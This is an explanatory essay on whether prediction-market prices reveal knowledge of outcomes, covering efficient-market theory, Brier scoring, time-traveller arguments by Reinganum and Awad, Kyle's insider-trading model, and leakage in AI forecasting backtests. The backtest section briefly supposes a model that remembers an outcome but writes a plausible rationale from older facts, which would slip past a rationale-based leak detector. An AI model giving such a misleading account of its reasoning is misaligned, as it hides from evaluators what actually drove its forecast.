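# Prediction-market prices as a test for knowledge of the outcome, in traders and in AI systems

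## Prediction-market prices and outcome information

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, such as elections, inflation figures, storms and football matches. The Iowa Electronic Markets have run since 1988, but the industry became large only recently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), exchanges under the US derivatives regulator listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. These are usually binary contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People treat the contract's price as a forecast. The price might also reveal whether someone already knows the outcome, because that person could easily profit by trading on it, and their buying should move the price. Awad (2026), in *Why the Future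 Isn't Trading*, uses this reasoning to argue that nobody trades from the future. The same reasoning suggests a way to detect AI systems that have seen the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

A contract that pays $1 if a strong earthquake strikes a certain region this year might trade at $0.30. A trader who knows the earthquake will happen can buy the contract and make 70 cents, a return of 233 percent. A trader who knows it won't happen can buy a "No" contract for 70 cents and make 30 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 30 percent expects to gain nothing by buying at $0.30, since 0.3 × $0.70 − 0.7 × $0.30 = 0.

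Fees only slightly reduce the profit of a buyer who knows the outcome. Until April 2025, Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, charged anyone who accepted another trader's offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026, *Makers or Takers*). At a price of $0.30, a buyer who knew the outcome paid $300 for 1,000 contracts plus a fee of $14.70, and made a profit of $685.30 when each contract paid out $1.

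The harder limit is how much anyone will sell at that price. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the offers on a Kalshi contract that paid out if US consumer prices rose by more than 0.3 percent in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, a Yes contract cost 32 cents and a No contract 72 cents, while the last Yes trade had been at 28 cents. "The price" of Yes could therefore mean 32 cents, 28 cents, or 30 cents, the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell. Only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts was on offer at 32 cents, and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. A trader who knew that the answer was Yes could have bought all of these and made roughly $6,800 before fees, but any further contracts would have cost more. Economists call the amount that a trade of a given size moves the price its price impact.

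### From a price to a probability

Kalshi's website shows last traded prices as percentages, and people commonly read a $0.60 contract as a 60 percent chance. The basic reason is that someone who thinks the event has probability q values the contract at q dollars on average, and so expects to gain by buying below q and selling above it. If everybody agreed on q, the price would settle there. But traders disagree, so it is not obvious what the price measures.

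Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analyzed a market in which each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to the trader's beliefs, and spends all of it on whichever side seems underpriced. At a Yes price of $0.30, a dollar buys 3.33 Yes contracts or 1.43 No contracts. Each Yes contract must be matched by a No contract, so 30 percent of the money must be on Yes. The price therefore equals the share of traders who think the event's probability is above the price, which can differ from the average belief. If that 30 percent are certain of the event and the other 70 percent put its probability just under 0.30, the average belief is close to 0.51. If the 30 percent put the probability just above 0.30 and everyone else thinks the event impossible, the average is close to 0.09. In general, a price p is compatible with any average belief between p² and 2p − p².

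Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real people don't bet their whole budget on a sliver of disagreement. In their basic model, traders have logarithmic utility (each extra dollar matters less the richer one is), and a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, a negative number meaning a sale. Stakes now grow in proportion to the disagreement. Setting purchases equal to sales makes the price equal the average belief, with each trader's belief weighted by wealth. Under other attitudes to risk the equality fails, but not by much: when beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, the gap is typically within one point. It widens when beliefs spread further or when the price nears $0 or $1.

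Wolfers and Zitzewitz also applied the idea to the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at $0.55, and polls found that about 62 percent of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. They looked for distributions of belief that fit both numbers under a range of assumptions about risk, and the average belief was always between 0.54 and 0.59. This suggests that mid-range prices are fairly close to the average belief and that Manski's case is an extreme one. Manski is still right that a price depends on who has the money and how boldly they bet, as well as on what people think.

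An average belief can also be wrong. In the Kalshi data, which cover more than 300,000 prices, events happened roughly as often as their prices implied. But buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60 percent of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. Fees can also distort prices. In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan uses a model in which prices would equal true probabilities if there were no fees. He finds that a fee on winnings generally makes the two differ, while a trading fee of equal size on both sides does not. A price of $0.30 therefore indicates a chance of roughly 30 percent.

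The averaging matters more than the slack for detecting knowledge. If one trader in the logarithmic model knows that the event will happen and has 1 percent of all the money, and everyone else's beliefs average 0.30, the price is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.307. The trader has staked everything and moved the price by less than a cent. The trader's knowledge would show clearly in the price only if the trader were very rich or the others noticed the trades and changed their minds.

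### Whether private knowledge is already in the price

The idea that prices absorb what individual traders know comes from the theory of efficient markets. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Competition among traders is supposed to make this happen. As Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes it, if the price does not reflect a signal of high value, traders buy on that signal and bid the price up until it does.

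The theory's predictions depend on which information counts as available, and Fama sorted its tests accordingly. Under the weak form, prices reflect their own history, so nobody can profit by studying the inflation contract's past prices. Under the semi-strong form, they also reflect everything obviously public, so reading about petrol prices and wages doesn't help either. Under the strong form, they reflect private information too. Even an official at the statistics agency who has already seen the inflation figure could expect no more profit than anyone else, because the price would already be $0 or $1.

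Only the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis implies that prices reflect private knowledge. This is easy to miss because people cite the hypothesis as though it were one claim. If the inflation contract trades at $0.30 the night before the announcement, when the official already knows the figure, that price is still consistent with the weak and semi-strong forms. Concluding that nobody knew the figure because the price stayed at $0.30 requires the strong form or something close to it.

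Fama never expected the strong form to hold exactly. The 1970 review already mentions dealers on the New York Stock Exchange who profited from seeing other people's unfilled orders, and corporate officers who knew things about their firms that the share price did not yet reflect. In a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. A more sensible version holds that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer profitable. This version supports the detector only for traders who have the information and are free to use it. For them, trading is clearly profitable, since a sure gain of 70 cents far exceeds a fee of one and a half cents.

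Tests of market efficiency also face what Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem. Testing whether a price properly reflects information requires a model of what the proper price would be, so a failed test may mean an inefficient market or a bad model. For a binary contract, the usual model is that price equals probability, which Manski disputes. Manski adds that the mathematical proofs of efficiency rely on strong assumptions about traders, who must start with the same beliefs, receive different pieces of evidence, update by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability), revise again on seeing the price, and know all this about one another.

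### Outcome information, leaks and channels

Outcome information is information about how an event turned out, or text that exists only because it turned out that way, such as a winning candidate's victory speech. An informed trader, more broadly, is anyone who knows something about the outcome that the price does not yet reflect. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, allow for two sources of this advantage: access to non-public information and better processing of public information. A pollster with a superior model of turnout and a clerk who has seen the count are both informed traders, but only the clerk has outcome information. A channel is the route by which information reaches a trader or an AI system. The clerk's channel is the ballot room, while a friend of the clerk might learn the count through a phone call.

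For AI systems the problem arises mostly in backtests. The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years. So researchers usually ask a system to "predict" past events whose outcomes they already know, a procedure that Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examine at length. Two dates govern it. The as-of date is the past date at which the system supposedly stands, and it may use nothing later. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data of the language model inside the system. (The cutoffs that developers publish are rougher than this definition, since their purpose is to tell users where a model's answers become unreliable.)

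Suppose that the as-of date is 1 March, the event resolves on 30 April and the training cutoff is 30 June. The model's training data may then include two months of text written after the outcome. A leak occurs when any outcome information from after the as-of date reaches the system's forecast. It can come through the training data or through a search tool, even if the model's own training stopped years earlier. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, stress that training data can leak the outcome even if they never include the benchmark question, because later events shape both the outcome and the text that people write afterwards. They compare the system's actual forecast with an honest forecast, the one it would have given using only information it was allowed to have.

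### Scoring a forecast against the price

The Brier score is the usual measure for comparing forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose the market price was 0.30, an AI system's forecast was 0.90, and the event happened. The price scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 and the system scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, so the system's score is better by 0.48. If the event had not happened, the price would have scored 0.09 and the system 0.81.

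The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Squaring the errors achieves this. If the true chance is 0.30, a forecaster who says 0.30 scores 0.21 on average, one who says 0 scores 0.30, and one who says 0.90 scores 0.57. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 when halved.

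### Knowing, and being seen to know

The price and the score bear on different questions. The first is whether the path of a price shows that someone knew the outcome, and the second is whether a forecast that scores better than the price shows that the forecaster knew it.

A market price can reflect knowledge of the outcome only if someone trades on that knowledge. A jump from $0.30 to $0.95 before any announcement suggests that someone knew the outcome, though a rich trader with a wrong hunch could also cause one. An AI system in a backtest usually places no orders, and the price shown beside its forecast was recorded before the test began, so that price can't show whether the system knew the outcome.

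A forecast that beats the market price does not by itself show that the forecaster knew the outcome. If a system gives an event a probability of 0.90 when the market price is 0.30, and the event happens, the system may have seen the outcome, reasoned better than the market, or been lucky. Even if 0.30 was the correct probability, a forecast of 0.90 would beat the price three times in ten. The outcome doesn't show what the correct probability was because, as Bossaerts and colleagues point out, an event that happened need not have been almost certain beforehand.

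Proof of a leak doesn't show that the information changed a trade or forecast. A trader or an AI system could have used outcome information if there was a way to get it, had it if it arrived, and used it if it changed the trade or forecast. The statistics official with a password to the inflation file could have used the figure. The official had the figure after opening the file, and used it if it was the reason for buying the contract. But the official might have opened the file and then placed a bet planned weeks before, which would mean having the figure without using it.

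Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, discuss this gap in insider-trading law. They argue that surveillance of trades can reveal an informational advantage, but that trading data alone cannot establish whether the trader obtained or used it in breach of a duty. AI systems at least provide written reasoning to examine. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's stated rationale into separate claims, traces each claim to a date, and estimates how much each one contributed to the prediction, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A late fact therefore counts more when it has more influence on the forecast. Because the method relies on the reasons the model writes down, it would have difficulty detecting a model that remembers the outcome but writes a plausible argument from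 older facts.

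## The argument that prices rule out traders from the future

Economists were arguing about traders from the future long before Kalshi offered bets on inflation. In *Is time travel impossible?*, Reinganum (1986) used the interest rate on a savings account as a "financial proof" that nobody will ever build a cheap time machine. Awad's argument from prediction markets descends from this proof and shares some of its weak points.

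### Reinganum's proof from interest rates

Suppose a time traveller deposits $100 in 1985 at 10 percent a year. Seven years later the account holds $194.87. Without waiting seven years, the traveller can go straight to 1992, withdraw the money, take it back to 1985 and deposit it again. Ten rounds turn $100 into about $79,000. Reinganum assumes that people prefer more wealth to less, so travellers will repeat this for as long as it is profitable. Their deposits push the interest rate down until $100 deposited in 1985 is still $100 in 1992. If time travel costs nothing, the nominal interest rate (the rate before adjusting for inflation) must therefore be zero at every date.

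Falling prices would be just as profitable. If an asset costs $100 in one period and $50 in the next, a traveller can buy it in the later period and sell it in the earlier one. So every financial asset would have to return exactly zero. It doesn't matter when time travel is invented, because travellers from the 25th century could collect interest in the 1980s and spend it in their own time. Reinganum therefore concludes from a bank's positive deposit rate that time machines will never exist. Periods of near-zero interest, such as the years after the 2008 financial crisis, are not evidence for travellers, because their trading would have to bring returns to zero on all assets at all times.

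The proof assumes that time travel is free and that many people can do it. Reinganum relaxes both assumptions. A fixed cost makes little difference if the traveller can use a long enough stretch of time: at 10 percent, one penny grows to a billion dollars in about 266 years. A monopoly makes more difference. Someone who owned the only time machine would notice that their own deposits were lowering the interest rate, and would stop before it reached zero, as a monopolist stops producing before the price collapses. Interest rates could then stay positive with a time traveller in the market. (The exception is an owner who can strike a separate bargain with every borrower. That owner would keep going until the last bargain paid nothing.)

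Positive interest rates are therefore much stronger evidence against many competing travellers than against one careful traveller. Awad makes a similar criticism, arguing that a traveller who took all the available interest would wreck the financial system and lose the opportunity to earn more. Prediction markets are supposed to avoid this problem.

### Awad's premises and proof

Awad's argument needs four premises:

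1. There is a single timeline, so a traveller to the past arrives in the same history that they came from.
2. At least one person in the future who can travel this way prefers more wealth to less.
3. That person can reach a prediction market and trade on it.
4. The market cannot cancel the trades afterwards.

A trader from the future would reach the past along a closed timelike curve, a path through space and time that returns to its starting point. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1949 that Einstein's equations permit such paths. The physicist Stephen Hawking conjectured in 1992 that the laws of physics prevent them from forming.

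Suppose a contract opens at a price p between $0 and $1. If the event will happen, the traveller makes a guaranteed profit of 1 − p on each Yes contract. That profit is still 1 cent at $0.99, so the traveller keeps buying until the price reaches $1. If the event won't happen, the traveller buys No until the price of Yes falls to $0. No price in between can last, because the traveller could still make a guaranteed profit.

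Awad also claims that the price goes to 0 or 1 immediately, which requires a further argument. The traveller can choose when to arrive, and the best time is usually when the market opens, before any news has moved the price. Competition also pushes travellers to arrive early. In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, Gans argues that if someone goes back to exploit an opportunity, somebody from further in the future will copy the time machine, pick the same opportunity and get there first. Gans turned this idea into a short paper on efficient markets with time travel, for which OpenAI's model o1-pro produced the proof in five minutes.

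A referee of Gans's paper wondered whether a traveller who arrived with nothing would have any money to trade. Even a small stake could grow quickly. Each winning bet at $0.30 a contract multiplies the stake by 3.33, so ten in a row would turn $100 into about $17 million before fees, if enough people were selling. Often too few are. In the Kalshi data of Bürgi and colleagues, the median contract had $8,982 staked on it in total, counting both sides, which is less than the traveller would have to stake by the fifth bet.

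The premise about cancelled trades fits some markets better than others. On Polymarket, a large exchange where people trade under pseudonyms from blockchain wallets, completed trades go onto a public ledger, but *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) describes an order book that is kept off that ledger. A Polymarket trader's winnings are therefore hard to reverse, while an unmatched order depends on the exchange's own systems.

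Awad compares the prediction that follows from the four premises with actual market prices. Prediction markets have settled hundreds of thousands of contracts, and according to Awad, their prices all move between 0 and 1 as news arrives and approach the final value only towards the end. No contract has jumped to 0 or 1 at the opening and stayed there until it paid out. Awad concludes that nobody is trading from the future.

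### A party and some tweets

Other people have looked for time travellers without involving money. Hawking gave a party on 28 June 2009 and sent out the invitations only afterwards, so only someone from the future could have known to come. Nobody did, as Walfisz recounts in *The day Stephen Hawking threw a time traveller party* (2023).

Nemiroff and Wilson (2013), in *Searching the Internet for evidence of time travelers*, looked for people who had mentioned something before anyone could have known about it. They needed names that were new, distinctive and likely to be remembered, and chose "Comet ISON", after a comet discovered in September 2012, and "Pope Francis", a name that no pope had used before March 2013. Google's dates were unreliable because it sometimes dated a page by an old news story when the search term came from a recent advertisement beside it. Facebook was also unsuitable,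 because users could backdate their posts. Twitter didn't allow backdating, and its search seemed complete. Nemiroff and Wilson found hundreds of tweets there about the comet and thousands about the pope, none of them clearly too early. The one candidate linked to a blog post whose writer was only speculating about a future Pope Francis.

In September 2013 they also asked time travellers to send a tweet or an email no later than that August, containing one of two hashtags. One hashtag meant that the traveller could change the past, and the other meant that the traveller could not. They searched Twitter for the first hashtag both before and after posting the request, since a tweet that appeared only in the second search would mean that the past had changed. They deliberately searched for the second hashtag only afterwards. If history is fixed, any tweet they were going to find already existed,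 so an early search that found nothing would have ruled out finding one later. They received nothing. They add that this proves little, as travellers may hide, may be unable to leave traces, or may never have used the chosen words.

Awad regards Hawking's party as nearly worthless as a test, because a traveller can only reach places on a closed timelike curve, and there may not have been one running through the party. Prediction markets cover many places and dates. Awad seems to overstate this difference, since anyone who had arrived somewhere on Earth in 2005 could have waited four years and travelled to the party. The better reason to prefer markets is that more travellers would have a motive to use them. Only a sociable traveller would attend a party, and only a careless one would tweet about a pope too early, but a great many people would want to profit from knowing an outcome in advance.

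### Events that the price can influence

So far the event has been something like an earthquake, whose outcome does not depend on the price of a contract. Awad calls such events causally inert. Other events are causally sensitive, meaning that the market price can help cause or prevent them. Elections may be an example. Santa Clara University's *When the Future Becomes a Trade* asserts that market odds in the 2024 US election influenced donors, volunteers and turnout.

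The difference lies in how the outcome depends on the price. Let f(p) be 1 if the event happens when the market price is p, and 0 if it doesn't. For an earthquake, f is constant. If the earthquake is coming, f(p) = 1 at every price, and a trader who knows this can push the price to $1 without affecting the outcome. For a sensitive event, the trader's purchases may change the outcome, so an extreme price is consistent with what the trader knows only if it is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Awad distinguishes three cases.

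Suppose donors support a candidate only if the candidate's contract trades at $0.40 or more, and the candidate wins only with their money. Then f(1) = 1. A traveller who knows that the candidate won buys until the price is $1, the donors give, and the candidate wins. This fixed point is stable because the donors would still give if the price dipped to $0.95, and the traveller could buy it back up. But f(0) = 0 as well, so there is an equally consistent history in which a traveller sells the contract down to $0 and the candidate loses. The price is extreme in both histories, as Awad predicts.

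Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain bank fails, and a regulator rescues the bank whenever the price reaches $0.50. Without a rescue, the bank fails. If f(p) is the payout when the price is p, then f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, so f has no fixed point. A traveller who remembers the failure and buys until the price is $1 will cause the rescue, which contradicts their memory. If the price affected only the chance of failure, say by making it 1 − p, ordinary traders could settle on $0.50, where the price equals the chance. A traveller who knows the outcome would still have reason to trade at $0.50, because they know whether the contract will pay $0 or $1.

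In a single timeline, something must therefore stop the traveller from pushing the price to $1. Perhaps the sellers run out, or the traveller forgets a password. Philosophers discuss such situations in terms of the bilking argument, in which someone sets out to prevent what their knowledge of the future depends on. *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument* quotes the philosopher Huw Price, who holds that time travel can be made to imply claims "of arbitrarily low probability". For example, it would be remarkable if a thousand travellers all forgot their passwords, even though a single forgotten password is not.

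The traveller can also profit from the bank's failure by keeping the price below 50 cents. Suppose 1,000 contracts are on offer at each price from 21 to 49 cents. Buying all 29,000 costs $10,150, the regulator does nothing, the bank fails, and the traveller makes $18,850. Buying another 1,000 at 50 cents would trigger the rescue, and the traveller would lose the whole stake. A sensible traveller therefore stops at 49 cents, so the price still looks like that of an uncertain outcome.

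An ordinary price in a market on a bank failure or an election therefore doesn't rule out a trader from the future, so Awad relies mainly on causally inert events. The payout on these is safe no matter who notices the trades, and a traveller supposedly has no reason to hide.

### One extreme contract, or all of them

Awad claims in the introduction that time travel implies at least one contract would show an extreme price from the start. The formal proposition is the much stronger claim that every contract would.

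A single trade at 28 cents in Kalshi's April 2025 inflation contract is enough to refute the stronger prediction. This partly excuses Awad for not examining any dataset in the empirical section, although the abstract refers to large ones. The chart of price paths is a drawing of what such paths would typically look like.

But the stronger prediction, that every price would be extreme, also needs stronger premises. A traveller who wanted money might make enough from ten contracts and stop. For every price to be extreme, someone would have to find it worthwhile to trade even the contracts with only $1,000 staked on them. This is conceivable, since a traveller with a file of outcomes and a trading program could cover thousands of markets, but it is an extra assumption. Awad's remark about closed timelike curves weakens the prediction further, because if travellers can reach only some places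 and dates, we would expect extreme prices only in the markets they can reach.

The weaker prediction follows much more naturally from a single greedy traveller, but refuting it requires checking every contract. The data for this exist. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses 64.7 million trades in 210,608 Kalshi contracts and 288.7 million trades in 218,000 Polymarket contracts. Its Kalshi records give the time, price and size of each trade and the outcome of each contract. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) covers 802,863 Polymarket markets that resolved between January 2023 and May 2026. Neither study looked for traders from the future.

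Such a search would be difficult because ordinary contracts often trade close to $0 or $1. Kalshi quotes prices only from 1 to 99 cents, so a price of exactly $0 or $1 can never appear there, but prices near those limits are common. About two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data, which go back at most ten days before closing, are at or below 10 cents or at or above 90. A contract on an actor with no hope of an Oscar might open at 1 cent, stay there for a month and pay nothing. Its price would follow almost exactly the path that Awad attributes to time travel, though public information would explain it. A useful search would look for contracts that opened close to certainty on questions that all the public evidence left open, such as whether an earthquake would strike in a particular week. It would need to find several, since a single one could be a rich trader's lucky guess.

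Studies of pricing errors offer some evidence. Polymarket runs contracts on the day's highest temperature, which trading has almost no effect on. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) found that contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents six hours before the day's peak paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Anyone who knew the peak temperature could have made money by selling the contracts that would lose.

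*Whether Is Not When* (2026) analyzed all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket's public ledger, together with 208 geopolitical events, each dated by its first report on the web. One day before those reports, prices correctly predicted only 56 percent of the events. They also correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, but traders could do this without knowledge from the future because central banks tend to signal their decisions in advance.

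Both results are evidence against time travellers trading in most markets. They don't rule out a traveller who bet on one day's temperature, because a single contract barely changes an average over many.

### Fees and locked-up money

A trader who is certain of the outcome may still have reasons not to pay $0.99 for a contract that pays $1. If the exchange keeps 5 percent of the payout, a winning contract brings in only $0.95, so a trader who knows the outcome will be Yes stops buying at that price. A trader who knows it will be No stops buying No at $0.95, which leaves Yes at $0.05.

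That calculation depends on the form of the fee. Under Kalshi's old formula, the profit on a winning contract was

1 − p − 0.07 × p × (1 − p) = (1 − p) × (1 − 0.07p),

which is positive at every price below $1. At $0.95 the buyer still made about 4.7 cents and at $0.99 about 0.9 cents, ignoring the rounding of fees to whole cents. Polymarket also multiplies its fee rate by p × (1 − p), and charges nothing at all on geopolitical markets. With fees of this kind, a trader who knows the outcome has no reason to stop at $0.95.

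Waiting for the payout is more expensive. If a contract pays out in two years and the trader could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar is worth 1/1.05², or about $0.91, today. A trader who knows the answer is Yes won't pay more than that for Yes, and one who knows it is No won't push the Yes price below about $0.09. Polymarket reduces this cost on some long-dated contracts by paying holders 4 percent a year on the value of their positions, a rate it can change. With that payment, the two-year contract would be worth about $0.98.

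Whether the cost of waiting applies to a time traveller depends on how the traveller can move through time. Reinganum's traveller could buy the contract, travel forward two years, collect the dollar and bring it back, so the money would never be tied up. If there were many such travellers, the 5 percent interest rate wouldn't exist. The objection is much stronger against someone who can travel only one way, or who has merely received a message from the future, and so must wait for the payout.

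Awad's prediction still holds despite these costs if it allows a margin. Prices should open near $0 or $1, perhaps within 10 cents for a contract that runs for two years and closer for one that settles next week. A price of $0.30 for a contract on tomorrow's temperature is still well outside that margin.

### Travellers who stay away, and other timelines

Mills (2023), in *The Economics of Time Travel*, doubts that people from the distant future would want our money. Capitalism is only a few centuries old, so there is little reason to expect someone from the 41st millennium to travel back to buy shares. Mills also expects time travel to take enormous amounts of energy. The only thing that might justify using that much is knowledge that we have and our descendants have lost but still depend on. Such knowledge should be very rare, since people keep many copies of what they depend on.

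Awad can reply that the argument needs only one exception in the whole future of humanity, which is a modest requirement. The objection that the trip would cost too much is harder to answer. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, even the busiest tenth of Kalshi contracts averaged only $526,245 in volume. If a trip takes the energy output of a star, profits from a prediction market will not cover it. Prices can therefore be evidence only against cheap time travel, and Reinganum limited the original conclusion to "inexpensive" machines. Nemiroff and Wilson point out that it might be possible to send back information without sending a person. If that were cheaper, the market argument would apply to whoever received the message.

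The objection Awad takes most seriously is that there may be more than one timeline. On some views of quantum mechanics, history branches, and a traveller to the past arrives on a different branch from the one they left. Travellers might have pushed every price to 0 or 1 on countless other branches but never visited ours. In that case, we could not infer from ordinary prices on our branch whether time travel is possible.

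Awad concedes that branching is logically consistent, but replies that it is unfalsifiable, because no observation on our branch could count against it, and that the argument was directed only at single-timeline travel, which prices can test. Restricting the argument in this way is fair, but branching could be untestable and still be true, and some versions of it can be tested. If travellers reached most branches, we should expect to be on a branch with travellers, so ordinary prices would be some evidence against that version. The only versions that prices can't test at all are those on which visits are rare, or which don't say how common visits are.

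The argument can also fail if travellers can rewrite the timeline. Jackson (2025), in *Where Are All The Tourists From 3025?*, models history by the number of time machines ever built in it. Each time travellers alter the past, that number rises or falls by one, with equal probability. In a history with j machines, each of these two changes happens at a rate proportional to j/(j + 1), so changes are more frequent when there are more machines. With no machines the rate is zero, because nobody can alter the past. The number therefore moves up and down, below some maximum, until it reaches zero and stays there. People who don't travel experience only the final version of history, so they never meet a time traveller.

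The result depends heavily on the model's set-up, in which history can keep changing until the number of visitors is zero. Jackson presents the model as speculative and offers it only to show that an absence of visitors doesn't prove time travel impossible. Gans reached a similar position from economics, arguing in 2008 that nobody would pay to develop a time machine if later travellers could always get to the profits first. In both accounts, nobody trades from the future even though the laws of physics permit time travel. So even if Awad is right that there are no such traders, that doesn't show whether time travel is physically possible.

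## Whether a trader who knows the outcome pushes the price all the way

A traveller who bets on an event the bet can't affect, such as an earthquake, can still gain by hiding, because hiding can keep the purchase price low. Awad holds that the traveller gains nothing, since the earthquake strikes whatever the contract costs, but this shows only that hiding doesn't change the payout. A traveller who buys 1,000 contracts at 30 cents makes a profit of $700. If the sellers become suspicious after the first hundred and raise their price to 90 cents, the profit on the same 1,000 contracts is only $160.

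Awad accepts this reasoning for elections, where a traveller might trade quietly, like the informed trader in the economist Albert Kyle's well-known model. But Kyle's model describes an inert event, because nobody's trading can change the asset's value.

### How much to buy at $0.30

Suppose a contract trades at $0.30, the event will happen, and every 100 contracts bought raise the price by 1 cent. The price impact, which economists write as λ, is then $0.0001 per contract. How far the trader should push the price depends on whether all the contracts in an order cost the same.

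In an auction they do. An order for x contracts clears at 0.30 + λx, and the profit is

x × (0.70 − λx).

Buying one more contract adds some profit but also raises the price the trader pays for all the others. The two effects balance at x = 0.35/λ, or 3,500 contracts, when the price is $0.65. On an exchange such as Kalshi, a buyer takes the cheapest offers first and pays the higher prices only on later contracts. The profit is then 0.70x − λx²/2, which grows until the price reaches $1.

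| Contracts bought | Final price | Profit if all cost the final price | Profit if bought step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | $0.475 | $919 | $1,072 |
| 3,500 | $0.65 | $1,225 | $1,838 |
| 5,250 | $0.825 | $919 | $2,297 |
| 7,000 | $1.00 | $0 | $2,450 |

Awad's proof, in which the traveller buys until no profit is left, therefore works if the offers don't change while the traveller is buying. Even then, the traveller has little reason to push the price all the way to $1, because moving it there from $0.90 means spending another $950 to make another $50.

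### Kyle's model of a single auction

Sellers usually change their offers as somebody buys, because they try to work out why that person is buying. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, derived the price impact from what the sellers can infer.

The model has three kinds of trader. An insider knows the asset's value v and orders x units. Noise traders order a total of u units for reasons unrelated to v. Market makers see only the combined total, y = x + u, and set the price equal to the value they expect given that total. Before trading, they believe v follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean p₀ and variance V. The noise u is also normal, with mean zero and variance U.

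Suppose that the market makers raise the price in proportion to the total order, so that p = p₀ + λy. The insider can't see u but expects it to be zero on average, so the expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x,

which is greatest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). As in the auction above, the insider buys half of what it would take to bring the price to v.

The market makers can work this out too. They know that the total order is (v − p₀)/(2λ) + u, and their best estimate of v rises with each unit of it by the covariance of v and y divided by the variance of y. That amount must equal the λ they started with:

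λ = (V/2λ) / (V/4λ² + U), which gives λ = ½ × √(V/U).

The price impact is therefore high when the market makers are very unsure of the value, and low when a lot of noise trading conceals the insider's orders. The insider's expected profit is (v − p₀)²/(4λ), which averages ½ × √(VU) over the possible values.

Substituting λ into the insider's order gives x = (v − p₀) × √(U/V), which has variance U, the same as the noise. Half the variance of the total order therefore comes from the insider's information and half from noise. After seeing the total order, the market makers are still left with a variance of V/2, so half of what the insider knew is missing from the price. If there were twice as much noise trading, the insider would trade twice as much and earn twice the profit, but the remaining variance would still be V/2, so a busier market would not bring more of the insider's information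 into the price.

Kyle's model assumes that the asset's value is normally distributed, but a binary contract is worth either $0 or $1. According to *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011), Back (1992) showed that the model has an equilibrium without that assumption, although the exact figure of one half comes from the normal case. The payout of a contract with a 30 percent chance of paying $1 has a standard deviation of 46 cents. If the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of about 2,300 contracts, Kyle's formula gives a rough estimate of the price impact, 1 cent per 100 contracts, as in the example above.

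### Trading slowly until the deadline

With many auctions one after another, the insider can spread the purchases out. Kyle let the time between auctions shrink to nothing, so that trading runs continuously from time 0 to time 1. The price impact is then constant, and the variance remaining at time t is

(1 − t) × V.

The price reflects half of the insider's information halfway through trading and all of it by the end. The insider makes √(VU) on average, twice as much as in a single auction.

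The market makers would not notice anything odd about the price while the insider was trading. It fluctuates by the same amount throughout, and they see no tendency for it to rise or fall. Noise traders cause nearly all of the fluctuation. The insider trades little by comparison, but always towards the true value, and so determines where the price ends up.

This weakens Awad's evidence, which is that prices wander between 0 and 1 and approach the final value only towards the end. Kyle's model predicts much the same path when one trader has known the outcome since the market opened. The two cases differ just before the announcement, when the insider has already pushed the price to the right value and an ordinary market may not have reached it. Polymarket's poor record on geopolitical events a day before the first reports is therefore better evidence against a lone trader from the future than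 any number of opening prices.

In Kyle's model, the insider knows when trading will end. In *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation*, the announcement comes at a random time, so the insider has no deadline for trading on the information, and it is no longer obvious that the price will come to reflect all of it. A contract on an earthquake this year has the same uncertainty, since it could be settled on any day. A time traveller would presumably know the day and could finish buying just before it. Someone who knew only that the earthquake was coming could buy slowly to keep the price low, but would risk it happening before they finished.

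*How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) points out that the price converges on whatever the insider believes, even if the belief is wrong.

### When sellers come back

In Kyle's model, a purchase raises the price permanently. The same 2008 review finds that price impact in real markets is generally temporary. After a burst of buying pushes the price up, new sellers arrive and the price falls part of the way back.

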